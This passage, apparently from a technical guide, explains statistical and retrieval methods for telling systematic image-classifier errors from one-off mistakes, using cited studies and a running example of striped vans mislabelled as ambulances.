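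A whole training image may resemble the query in many ways, and only one of them may matter. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) matches parts of images instead. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of a leopard "cheetah". The method marked three parts of the leopard and linked each to a similar part of a training image of a cheetah. The matches suggest that the classifier confused the two animals because of their similar spots and bodies.

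The method works on the grid of activations from the last convolutional layer, before pooling removes the information about location:

1. Compute how much each position in the grid contributes to the predicted class, and select the position that contributes most.
2. Retrieve the 50 training images that are most similar to the query in the penultimate layer.
3. In each of them, keep only the positions that contribute at least a fifth as much as that image's most important position.
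4. Return the position whose activations are closest to those selected in the query.

The third step excludes parts that look similar but hardly affected the classification. A second version divides images into about 30 irregular patches and passes each patch through the network separately, so it also works for networks without convolutional layers. It linked a zebra mislabelled "fence" to blue backgrounds and grassy fields in training images of fences.

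For the leopard error, the developer would search the test set for other leopards, especially close-ups of their coats. For the zebra error, the more informative neighbours would be other animals in fields under a blue sky, since a rule based on the background should affect them too.

Kenny and colleagues describe the matching parts as the places where the classifier learned the feature, but similarity alone can't establish that. They tested whether the parts their method marks as important matter for learning in general by covering those parts in the training images, continuing training on the altered images and measuring accuracy on test images. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 62% when they covered random patches. On ImageNet, the figures were 66% and 68%, even though the patches covered about two thirds of each image on average. The marked parts clearly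 matter for the birds, but the evidence is much weaker for ImageNet, where the zebra and leopard errors occurred. To show that particular parts caused one error, they would have to remove those parts, retrain and check whether the error disappeared.

To study how the explanations affect people, they showed 163 participants 24 misclassified images, each next to a similar training image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct. Half of the examples had a box around the matching parts. In one set of images, the box raised the average rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04. One such image showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier labelled "lemon". The result is fragile because the researchers chose the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.036. A box could still make a developer too forgiving of an error,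 or correctly draw attention to a second object that the label ignores.

### How many test images a verdict needs

Whatever the training images suggest, the developer still needs an error rate from images that the classifier has not trained on. Suppose a group makes up a share q of all images. The chance that n randomly chosen test images contain at least one member of the group is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

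If striped delivery vans make up one in 5,000 images, a test set of 2,000 other images has only a 33% chance of containing a second one. For the error to repeat, the classifier must also mislabel that van. If the vans make up a share q of all images and the classifier mislabels a share r of them, the chance of at least one further error among n other images is 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ. The table uses q = 1/5,000 and r = 45%.

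| Test images | Expected striped vans | Chance of at least one striped van | Chance of at least one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 59% |
| 50,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A developer with 10,000 test images would therefore miss this systematic error about four times in ten, even with a perfect distance measure. At this rate, collecting the 20 striped vans in the earlier example would take about 100,000 test images.

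If the classifier labels all m lookalikes correctly, the highest error rate r that is plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − r)ᵐ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3/m. With 30 lookalikes, all labeled correctly, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. To bring the bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 correctly labeled lookalikes and no errors.

Much less data can be enough to show that an error is systematic. The classifier mislabels about 2% of plain vans. If it mislabeled striped vans at the same rate, the chance of two or more errors among ten striped vans would also be about 2%. So two errors in ten would be fairly strong evidence of a pattern, and the 9 errors in 20 from the earlier example leave almost no doubt.

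These figures all assume that the lookalikes are independent and that the developer did not choose them based on the classifier's predictions. Thirty frames from one video of a passing van provide little more evidence than a single photograph. Searching by the classifier's own activations inflates the error rate, so two errors among the ten nearest neighbours are weaker evidence of a systematic error than two among ten vans the developer picked by eye.

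### Searching a large pool from the web

When the test set holds too few lookalikes, the developer can search a larger collection. Singla, Chegini and colleagues did this to repair a classifier in *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022). They chose 160 ImageNet classes on which 20 otherwise accurate networks did badly. For each name of each class, they searched the photo site Flickr and collected links to the first 30,000 results. After removing links that appeared under several classes, they had about 953,000 images. The images' labels are unreliable because a search result often doesn't show the object named in the search term.

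The researchers took their errors from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the same classes. They split the images that a ResNet-50 got wrong into 1,031 seed errors for the search and 719 held-out errors only for evaluating the result. They removed pool images that were too similar to any test image, since training on near-copies would have made the repair look better than it was.

For each seed error, they searched the pool images returned for the correct class and retrieved those closest to the error by Euclidean distance in the penultimate layer. They set aside four of these images per error for validation and added 46 to the training set, for a total of 47,426 new training images. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet plus these images. For comparison, they trained other networks with the whole pool or with the same number of random pool images from the same classes.

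| Images added to the training set | Seed errors corrected | Held-out errors corrected | Accuracy on ImageNet, 160 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 62.9% |
| The whole pool | 18.5% | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Random images | 16.8% | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| Neighbours by ResNet-50 activations | 32.4% | 28.1% | 64.6% |
| Neighbours by DINO activations | 36.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |

The first row contains zeros because both sets consist of images that the original network got wrong. Compared with the random images, which are a fairer baseline, the best search corrected about 68 more of the 719 held-out errors, or 9.4 percentage points more. Accuracy on all 1,000 classes stayed at about 76.5%. About 70% of the held-out errors remained.

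The gain could mean that many seed and held-out errors have common causes, which would make them systematic. A simpler explanation is that the search helped by filtering out bad labels, since a pool image that closely resembles a real picture of a king snake is more likely to show a king snake than a random search result is. Retrieving neighbours of correctly classified images from the same classes would have distinguished the two explanations, because it would filter the labels equally well without targeting the errors.

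DINO, a network that learned from images without labels, gave the best results, but it beat the ResNet-50 activations by only 1.5 percentage points, or about 11 held-out images. Singla and colleagues also compared the networks on photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as a bird at night. Neighbours shared the same object far more often than the same setting, and DINO matched both better than the ResNets did. A search for striped vans may similarly return many vans but few with stripes.

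Using the penultimate layer also makes a search of this size practical. LPIPS, a standard measure of how similar two images look, combines several layers and uses 484,992 numbers per image. Comparing one image with a million others took 19 minutes and 1.8 terabytes of storage with LPIPS, but 5 seconds and 7.6 gigabytes with the penultimate layer's 2,048 activations.

A developer could use the same search to diagnose an error without retraining the classifier. For the striped van, the developer would retrieve perhaps 100 pool images, correct their labels by hand and count how many the classifier gets wrong. Limiting the search to results for the correct class, as Singla and colleagues did, would be a mistake here, because a search among delivery vans would never find the striped bus that could point to a stripe rule. Singla and colleagues introduced the limit because an open search for lookalikes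 of a king snake returned pictures without king snakes, which would be harmful as training data.

The error rate in the pool may differ from the rate in use, because Flickr photos of vans differ from street-camera images. The pool can show that the error repeats, but estimating how often it will occur requires images from the setting where the classifier is used. Developers can also take new photographs, which is most useful once they have a specific cause to test.

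### When enough kinds of error have turned up

Even with a large collection of images, we don't know how many systematic errors remain undiscovered. A team based mainly at the University of Bremen has worked on this problem for freight trains that run without staff on board, whose cameras have to detect obstacles on the track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) outlines a statistical test for kinds of obstacles that a network always misses. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops the test in detail.

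The method first clusters images by what they show and how the network labels them. For example, all images of fallen trees that the network labels as a clear track form one cluster. It then divides the clusters into classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of gradual blends connects them and the network's label stays the same at every point along the chain. Images in the same class need not have similar activations, because the two ends of a long chain may have little in common.

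To decide when it has seen enough classes, the method uses the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets someone must buy to get every picture card in a series. If an image falls into class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images needed to see all the classes is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ ( 1 − ∏ (1 − e^(−pᵢx)) ) dx,

where the product runs over all known classes. Rare classes dominate the result, just as the rarest card determines how long a collection takes. The test then proceeds in steps:

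1. Estimate each class's probability from the training and validation images.
2. Draw random batches of labelled images, each large enough to contain every known class.
3. If a batch misses a known class, or if a new class appears, increase the batch size and draw more images.
4. Once no new classes appear, simulate the same test with one additional class of probability p. Lower p until at least one simulated batch misses that class, and take this p as the worst case for a class that the real test missed.

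The total probability of a dangerous error is then the combined probability of all known classes of missed obstacles, plus an allowance for unseen classes. The method assumes that the network misses every obstacle in an unseen class.

Peleska and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, making 330 error classes, each with a probability of about 0.00012. By the formula, the expected number of images needed to see every class is 52,617, and in simulations 90,000 were always enough. Five batches of 90,000 would put the rate of missed obstacles at 2%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. An additional error class with a probability of one in 10,000 would have appeared in every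 batch. One with a probability of one in 100,000 was absent from one of the five simulated batches, so the researchers take that probability as the bound for an unseen class.

The bound is reasonable, but deriving it doesn't require the simulation. A class goes unnoticed only if it appears in none of the five batches. By the formula for rare groups, a class with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of being absent from 450,000 images. The same calculation applies to the combined probability of all unseen classes, because a single image from any of them would have revealed a new class.

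A simple random test without classes would need about 368,000 images to estimate the rate of missed obstacles with similar precision. Peleska and colleagues prefer their method because people may choose images that look varied to them but that the network processes in much the same way. Checking that every known class has appeared partly guards against this.

Whether the method is practical depends on how many classes a real network has. If most missed obstacles formed classes of their own, new classes would keep appearing and the test would never end. The classes also have no descriptions, so a developer who found a new one would have to examine its images to learn what they share, and would need correctly classified images for comparison.

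Systematic errors matter especially for these trains because the proposed safety design relies on several detectors failing independently. Gleirscher and colleagues accept an error rate of 4% for each detector and combine three modules of two detectors each. They estimate that one module misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.0016. With two obstacles or unusable images a day, the chance that all three modules fail together is

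(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well below the target of 10⁻⁷. But if all three modules had learned the same mistake and always failed together, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 1,000 times the target. The researchers propose checking the independence of the two detectors in a module by comparing which pixels each relies on. Two detectors could still use different pixels and miss the same obstacles, so a comparison of their actual errors would be more convincing.

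Peleska and colleagues planned to apply their method to real and artificially altered railway images, but no such test seems to have been published yet. When they wrote, there was no public collection of images showing real obstacles on railway tracks. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) released images from a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany, but still considered the public data insufficient. By August 2026, the European rail research partnership Europe's Rail had described, in its report *D7.5* (2026), a detector fine-tuned on that collection and one other. Testing the method on a network of this kind could at least show whether the number of classes stays in the hundreds, as the invented example assumes, or keeps growing with every batch.

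## Reading the retrieved images

The search returns a short list of images, which the developer then has to interpret. For each neighbour, the developer notes the true class, the label the classifier gave it and anything it visibly shares with the striped van, such as a stripe, a type of street or a camera angle.

### Patterns in the list

| What the neighbours show | What it suggests | Example for the van |
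|---|---|---|
| The query's true class, with the same wrong label | The classifier regularly confuses two classes | Other delivery vans labelled "ambulance" |
| Several true classes with the same wrong label, and a shared object or background | A shortcut based on context | A van, a bus and a caravan with orange stripes, all labelled "ambulance" |
| Only correctly labelled members of the predicted class | An isolated error, or a group that the test set lacks | Only real ambulances |
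| Nothing close to the query | An unusual image | Assorted vehicles, all with quite different activations |
| Members of the predicted class, and the query looks like one too | A wrong label in the test set | Real ambulances, and the "van" turns out to be one |

Real lists often mix these patterns, so it helps to know how common each kind of error is. In the expert review by Vasudevan and colleagues, one network made more than four times as many mistakes by confusing similar classes as by relying on spurious correlations. Another 14.3% of its mistakes involved objects with no ImageNet class of their own, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster", and 7.9% involved unusual examples of a class. If a list fits both of the first two rows, confusion between similar classes is the better first guess, at least for a network like that one.

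Dog breeds give a clear example of a regular confusion. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, searched ImageNet's validation set for neighbours of images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. For a Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz", another large white dog, the model made the same mistake or its reverse on the closest images. For beagles and basset hounds, the retrieved photographs showed the dog from above or with its legs out of view, and leg length is a major difference between the two breeds.

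The matching class pairs are less informative than they look. Levin and colleagues compared gradients, which depend on both the true and the predicted class, and used only the size of each gradient, not its sign. Two errors that involve the same pair of classes will therefore tend to look similar, whichever of the two is the true class. The hidden legs are a more interesting result, because the measure has no built-in bias toward pictures without legs.

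Contextual shortcuts are harder to recognise with a rule. Peychev and colleagues describe a picture of a ski mask and alps that a network labelled "ski", though it shows no skis. Their program attributes an error to context if the predicted class and one of the true classes appear together in at least two other images. It caught only 7 of the 52 errors that the expert panel had attributed to spurious correlation. It assigned 22 of the others to milder categories and left the remaining 23 unexplained. The rule also works only for context that is itself an ImageNet class, so it would miss an orange stripe. A person who looks through the neighbours is more likely to notice the stripe.

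A feature shared by the retrieved images didn't necessarily cause the error, since the images may share several. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a study of neighbours in every layer of a network, examines a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had linked the error to skin colour. Seven of the ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed black players, which fits that explanation. But many of the ten also showed a ball in the air, and the players often wore white and held their arms in a similar position. When the researchers cropped the ball out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players on grass. The ball evidently mattered, but the crop can't rule out that skin colour also contributed.

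If the list contains only correctly labelled members of the predicted class, another possibility is that no available label fits the object. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a picture of two butterflyfish, which ImageNet has no class for. The official label is "coral reef", after the background, and the classifier chose "rock beauty", a similar fish. The ten most similar training images by CLIP embedding were all rock beauties. Such errors can easily be systematic, because the classifier has to give every butterflyfish some wrong label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that trained annotators relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and found that about 5% of the images had no correct ImageNet label.

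### Unusual images and wrong labels

A search for ten neighbours always returns ten images, however far away they are. The developer can judge whether they are close by comparing their distances with those of the neighbours retrieved for other test images. Caicedo and colleagues use a related test and call an image an outlier if it lies farther from the centre of its class than 95% of images do. One of their outliers is a triumphal arch that a network labelled "suspension bridge" with a probability of 54%. Its neighbours were a mixture of bridges, arches, fountains and viaducts, which gives little reason to suspect that the network followed any particular rule.

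*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* offers a more formal measure, called credibility. For each layer, the method retrieves the 75 nearest training images and counts how many have a different label from the one under consideration. It then adds up the counts from all the layers. Credibility is the share of images in a separate, ordinary set whose totals are at least as high. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own confidence averaged 33%. A low value means that the training data offer little support for the label, which is a reason to call the van unusual before calling it a one-off.

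The last pattern in the table suggests a wrong label. Caicedo and colleagues show a picture labelled "rugby ball" that their network classified as "seashore" with a probability of 66%. The neighbours were mostly beach scenes, whether the search used raw activations or contributions to the class score, and the picture also shows a beach, so the researchers suspect that the label is wrong. The neighbours alone would not be enough evidence, because the contribution neighbours of the picket fence also matched the network's prediction, which was wrong.

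Credibility can automate part of this check. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one. It found wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a 4 labelled as a 9, among handwritten digits and house numbers, but no wrong labels among traffic signs.

Wrong labels are especially common in collections of difficult images. ImageNet-Hard contains images that every classifier in a set got wrong, however the researchers cropped them, and about half of it comes from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,646 of its images to their originals. Human annotators had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of these, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Volkov and colleagues also found that ImageNet's label errors carry over into test sets built from it. A developer who searches such a collection for more errors like the van's should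 expect many of them to come from wrong labels rather than from the classifier.

### Why neighbours usually share the predicted label

An error isn't necessarily systematic just because the image's neighbours all have the same predicted label. Images with similar activations usually share a label, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a reflection on the windscreen, which no other photograph contains, gave one van the activations of a typical ambulance. The classifier would very probably label all ten of the van's nearest neighbours "ambulance" too, even though the error was a one-off.

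The neighbours' labels can replace the network's last layer with little change in accuracy. The method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* chooses the label with the most support among the neighbours across all layers. On handwritten digits, it was right for 99.1% of test images, compared with 99.2% for the original network. On traffic signs, the figures were 93.6% and 93.4%.

The neighbours' true classes help show whether an error is systematic. If most of the ten images the classifier labelled "ambulance" are actually delivery vans, it has made the same mistake repeatedly. If all ten are ambulances, the list shows which class it confused the van with.

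People easily miss this difference when the display doesn't show it. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to judge whether a classifier had identified a bird's species correctly. One group saw five example images from the predicted species and rejected 22% of the wrong answers. The other group saw the nearest image from each of the five most probable species and rejected 49%. The second group also accepted fewer of the correct answers (80% compared with 91%), but its overall accuracy was about ten percentage points higher.

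*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in all, that used the three nearest training images to explain classifications of handwritten digits. According to *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people who saw these examples considered the classifier's errors "less incorrect" than people who saw none. Ford and Keane (2025) tried a remedy in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. They showed 98 people digits from Kannada, an Indian script they could not be expected to know, and asked how correct each label was on a scale from 1 to 5. Wrong labels averaged 2.83 with ordinary nearest neighbours from the predicted class and 2.49 with typical examples of that class, while ratings of correct labels barely changed. By their formula, the choice of examples depends only on the predicted class, not on the query.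 Putting a few typical ambulances next to the van may therefore be useful.

A sensible display for the van would show its nearest neighbours with their true classes, a few typical ambulances, and the nearest images from the runner-up classes. But the developer shouldn't just pick the class with the closest example. When Nguyen and colleagues chose among a bird classifier's ten most probable species by cosine similarity to the nearest example, accuracy fell from 86% to 60%.

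### A fairer count

The developer can control for the shared label by comparing only images that the classifier labeled "ambulance". Their activations all lead to that label, so the label can't explain why some are closer to the van's than others. The developer can then check whether false positives are unusually common among the closest images.

In the invented test set, the classifier labels 100 images "ambulance", including the query. Of the other 99, 80 are real ambulances and 19 are false positives: 8 striped delivery vans, 8 plain ones and 3 other vehicles. The developer ranks all 99 by their distance from the query, using whichever distance measure suits the layer. These are the ten nearest:

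| Rank | What the image shows | Is "ambulance" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Striped delivery van | No |
| 2 | Striped delivery van | No |
| 3 | Ambulance | Yes |
| 4 | Striped delivery van | No |
| 5 | Striped bus | No |
| 6 | Striped delivery van | No |
| 7 | Ambulance | Yes |
| 8 | Plain white delivery van | No |
| 9 | Striped delivery van | No |
| 10 | Ambulance | Yes |

Seven of the ten are wrong. If the false positives had nothing to do with the query, the ranking would be like a shuffled pack of 99 cards with 19 marked ones, and the developer would have dealt the top ten. The expected number of marked cards is 10 × 19/99, or about 1.9. The probability of at least w marked cards comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

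P(at least w wrong) = Σ C(M, j) · C(N − M, k − j) / C(N, k),

where the sum runs over j from w to k. N is the number of images compared (99), M the number of false positives among them (19) and k the number of neighbours (10). C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For seven or more, the probability is about 0.0003, so chance is a poor explanation. If only two of the ten had been wrong, the probability of at least that many would have been about 0.61, and the list would have given no reason to suspect a pattern.

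Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to find clusters of disease. Patients live close together wherever many people live, so a map of patients alone proves little. The Cuzick–Edwards test, which *A comparison of spatial clustering and cluster detection techniques for childhood leukemia* applies to cases in Ohio, therefore maps healthy people as well. It counts how many of the k people nearest to each patient are also patients, and compares the total with what random labelling of the same locations would produce. The correctly labelled ambulances play the part of the healthy people. The version for a single patient is closest to the van's count, and *Investigation of spatio-temporal cancer clusters using residential histories in a case–control study* writes it for patient i as

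Qᵢ = Σ ηᵢⱼ cⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if person j is a patient and ηᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i. With false positives in place of patients, Q for the van is 7.

The count doesn't give the error rate for striped vans, because it leaves out the 11 that the classifier labelled correctly. To get that rate, a developer has to count errors on fresh images of striped vans. The count doesn't identify the cause either. The list includes five of the eight other mislabelled striped vans but only one of the eight plain ones, which suggests that the stripe may cause the error. But if the six vans on the list were drawn at random from those 16, at least five would be striped about 6% of the time. The striped bus is a further hint that a van's shape isn't necessary for the error.

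### Confidence, repeated tests and the number of neighbours

False positives can be close together without a common cause. An image that the classifier labels "ambulance" with a probability of 55% is usually near the boundary where the label changes, and errors are common there. Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) saw this in a network that diagnoses eye diseases from cross-sectional scans of the retina (*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*). When they reduced each scan's 256 activations to a point on a plane, the misclassified scans formed blocks along the borders between classes, while correctly classified ones filled the interiors. If the van is also near a boundary, low confidence may be the only reason some of its neighbours are errors.

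The developer can deal with this by comparing only images of similar confidence. Suppose the classifier gives the van a probability of 80% for "ambulance", and gives 40 of the other 99 images, including all ten neighbours, a probability between 70% and 90%. If 16 of those 40 are false positives, the expected number of false positives among ten images chosen at random is 4 rather than 1.9, and the probability of seven or more rises from 0.0003 to about 0.03. The same ten neighbours are then much weaker evidence of a pattern.

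Such adjustments also matter in studies of disease. *Case-control geographic clustering for residential histories accounting for risk factors and covariates* looked for clusters of bladder cancer in southeastern Michigan. With 25 neighbours, adjusting for known risk factors raised the probability of so much clustering by chance from 0.003 to 0.055. With ten neighbours, the probability rose only from 0.001 to 0.004, so the apparent strength of the evidence also depended on the number of neighbours.

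The van's count also depends on k. In the last row of the table, we assume that two of the next ten images are false positives.

| Nearest images compared | Wrong | Expected | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 9 | 3.8 | 0.003 |

Three neighbours are too few to show much, while twenty start to include many ordinary ambulances. A developer who tries all four values and reports only the best result somewhat overstates the evidence, usually without meaning to. To avoid this, the developer can choose the values in advance, as *Production-Type-Specific Spatial and Space–Time Clustering of High-Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Outbreaks* does with 3, 5, 7 and 10 neighbours for outbreaks on Korean farms. The developer can also use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest probability by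 the number of tests. For the van, the corrected probability after four tests is about 0.001, which is still convincing.

The developer can also fix the number of errors instead of k. *An exact test to detect geographic aggregations of events* describes a method by Besag and Newell that keeps adding the nearest areas until they contain a preset number of cases. Similarly, the developer could go down the van's list until they have found five false positives. That takes six images, whereas a random order would take 25 on average and would take six or fewer with a probability of about 0.0009. The preset number is arbitrary too, but it makes sense if the developer has decided beforehand how many repeated errors would justify an investigation.

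The correction becomes more demanding when the developer tests every error in the test set. With 2,000 errors, the Bonferroni correction turns the van's 0.0003 into more than 0.5. *Clustering of childhood acute leukemia in Finland* uses the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The method sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

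pᵢ ≤ 0.05 · i/m,

where i is the rank. It flags that result and all those before it. If the van ranked 100th among the 2,000 errors, the limit would be 0.0025, and the van would pass easily. Several of the flagged errors may still belong to one pattern, since the striped vans appear in each other's lists.

### What a confusion matrix adds

A simpler way to look for repeated errors needs no activations at all. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often the classifier gives each label to images of each true class. The retinal network shows how much one can reveal. Sherifi and colleagues tested it on 10,933 scans, and it was right for 95% of them. But of the 1,137 scans that it labelled "drusen", which are small deposits under the retina, 285 showed something else:

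| True class | Scans in the test set | Wrongly labelled "drusen" | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal new blood vessels (CNV) | 3,746 | 176 | 4.7% |
| Healthy retina | 5,139 | 96 | 1.9% |
| Swelling from diabetes (DME) | 1,161 | 13 | 1.1% |

Of the 285 false positives, 176 came from scans with new blood vessels. If the network had made this mistake equally often in all three classes, about 106 would have. If the scans are independent, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the network regularly confuses these scans with drusen.

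Several causes would produce the same table. The two conditions may look alike on many scans. The network also shrinks each scan to a grid of 14 by 14 positions, which Sherifi and colleagues suggest could remove small details, though they didn't test this. The training procedure may also have contributed. Because drusen were the rarest class, the researchers gave each drusen scan almost six times the weight of a healthy one, which could make the network more likely to label doubtful scans as drusen.

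A few patients might also account for many of the errors. The researchers divided the data by scan, not by patient, so several of the 176 scans could come from the same eye. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network don't narrow down the causes much, because the study includes them for only four misclassified scans, only one of which was labelled "drusen". Sherifi and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish the cause. The experiment also covers only one training run, so another run might distribute the errors differently.

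For the street scenes, a confusion matrix would show 17 of 400 delivery vans under "ambulance", but not that 9 of those 17 errors come from the 20 striped vans. The striped bus would appear as a single error in another row, with nothing to connect it to the vans, whereas the neighbour list puts it next to them.

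## Finding groups among all the errors in a test set

The neighbour list for the striped van started from a single image. A test set may contain 2,000 errors, and many of their neighbour lists will overlap. For example, the nine mislabelled striped vans are mostly neighbours of each other. A clustering algorithm divides the images into groups with similar activations. Recurring errors should end up in groups, with isolated errors outside them, and the developer can check which group, if any, contains the query van.

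If the van image is in a group whose images share something a person can describe, that is evidence of a systematic error. If it is outside every group, the error may be a one-off. The strength of either conclusion depends on the algorithm, because some algorithms put every image into a group, even if it fits badly.

If the algorithm receives only the errors rather than all the test images, every group it forms has an error rate of 100%, so the developer still has to look for similar images that the classifier labelled correctly.

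### Classes that activate the same units

The coarsest approach groups errors by class. Tian and colleagues built a tool, DeepInspect, that ignores errors on single images and looks only for those that affect a whole class. For each unit N and each class C, it computes how often the unit fires:

P(N | C) = (images labelled C on which N outputs more than 0.5) / (all images labelled C).

Here C is the label the classifier chose, so the tool doesn't need true labels. Each class has a vector of firing rates, one per unit (26,560 for ResNet-50). DeepInspect computes the Euclidean distance between the vectors for every pair of classes and flags the pairs whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average. A unit that fires on 90% of "ambulance" images adds 0.01 to the squared distance if it fires on 80% of "delivery van" images, and 0.64 if it fires on 10% of them.

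The researchers checked the flagged pairs against the pairs that each classifier confused unusually often, which they identified using true labels. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labels per picture, 178 of the 3,160 pairs of classes were confused this often. DeepInspect flagged 394 pairs, including 138 of the 178, so it caught 78% of the confused pairs, but only 35% of the pairs it flagged were correct. On ImageNet it flagged almost 74,000 pairs, of which 5% were correct, compared with the 1% expected from random choice.

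The paper's headline average precision of 72.6% matches the results for the closest 1% of pairs rather than for the default threshold. Even among the closest pairs, DeepInspect was correct on only 21% for ImageNet, while a baseline that simply compared the last layer's weights for the two classes was correct on 32%.

The same distances can reveal a bias that comes from context. One classifier often labelled a man with a baby "woman", and its firing rates for "baby" were much closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man". DeepInspect scores such a difference as

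bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b)),

where Δ is the distance between two classes. If "baby" is at distance 2 from "woman" and 3 from "man", the bias is 0.2.

For the street scenes, DeepInspect might flag "ambulance" and "delivery van" as a confused pair. It could not single out the stripe, because it averages firing rates over the whole class and only 5% of the vans have a stripe. A developer with a labelled test set would learn more from the confusion matrix. DeepInspect is more useful when there are many unlabelled images.

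### The Spotlight: a region with high loss

An algorithm has to work with individual images to find groups that are smaller than a class or span several classes. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches the penultimate layer for a region where the classifier's loss is high. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the classifier gives a van a 90% probability of being a "delivery van", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 20%, the loss is about 1.6.

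The region has a centre μ and a precision τ. An image with activations xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

With τ = 0.25, for example, an image at the centre has weight 1, an image at distance 1 has weight 0.75, and everything at distance 2 or more has weight 0. The algorithm then looks for the μ and τ that maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and S is a minimum total weight. Without S, the best region would contain only the single worst image.

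The search begins with a region that covers the entire data set. In 5,000 small adjustments, the algorithm moves the region's centre towards images with high losses and gradually lets the region shrink. To find a second region, it reduces the losses of the images already covered and starts again. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The researchers tried this on FairFace, a set of about 100,000 face photographs, with a ResNet-18 trained to predict perceived gender. The first five regions contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for age, race or pose. For comparison, they ran GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters each class separately. The images in its three worst clusters had the same label but little else in common.

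On ImageNet's validation set, the regions were much broader, covering people at work, tools, green plants, food together with people posing, and dogs. d'Eon and colleagues describe these as superclasses that the network recognises but can't divide correctly. The required region size, S, may partly explain this breadth. They set S to 2% of the images, which is 1,000 images for ImageNet, as many as in 20 classes, so a region could hardly isolate one kind of dog.

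For the same reason, the Spotlight would probably miss the striped vans. In a test set of 100,000 images with 20 striped vans, the total weight would have to be at least 2,000, and the striped vans could account for at most 1% of it. Lowering S may not help much, since d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% and saw no common theme in the smallest regions.

Averaging over a region has an advantage over listing the worst errors. When the researchers applied the method to Amazon reviews, the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a scathing review with a four-star rating. The method instead found regions of reviews in Spanish and of long reviews of novels. These results, like those for images, depend on people's judgement of what the regions contain. The results for chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

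### Domino: a mixture of groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, divide all the test images into groups at once. They first turn each image into an embedding z, using CLIP for ordinary photographs. Then they fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups with different statistics. Each group j has a typical location and spread in the embedding space, a distribution of true labels y and a distribution of predicted labels ŷ. The model chooses these to maximise

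Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where P(j) is the share of images in group j. The fitting alternates between two steps: estimate how likely each image is to belong to each group, then recompute every group's statistics from its likely members.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels affect the grouping. Suppose the query van's embedding fits two equally large groups of delivery vans equally well, but the classifier labels 5% of the first group and 50% of the second "ambulance". With γ = 0, the van is equally likely to belong to either group. With γ = 1, its "ambulance" label makes the second group ten times as likely as the first, and with γ = 2, a hundred times as likely. A very large γ would group the images by their true and predicted labels alone, as a confusion matrix does.

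This preference for uniform groups also inflates their error rates, because a striped van that the model classifies correctly tends to end up in the group with few errors. A developer can correct for this by fitting the groups on one half of the data and measuring the error rate on the other. Domino allows this because it can assign a new image to a group using only the image and its true label.

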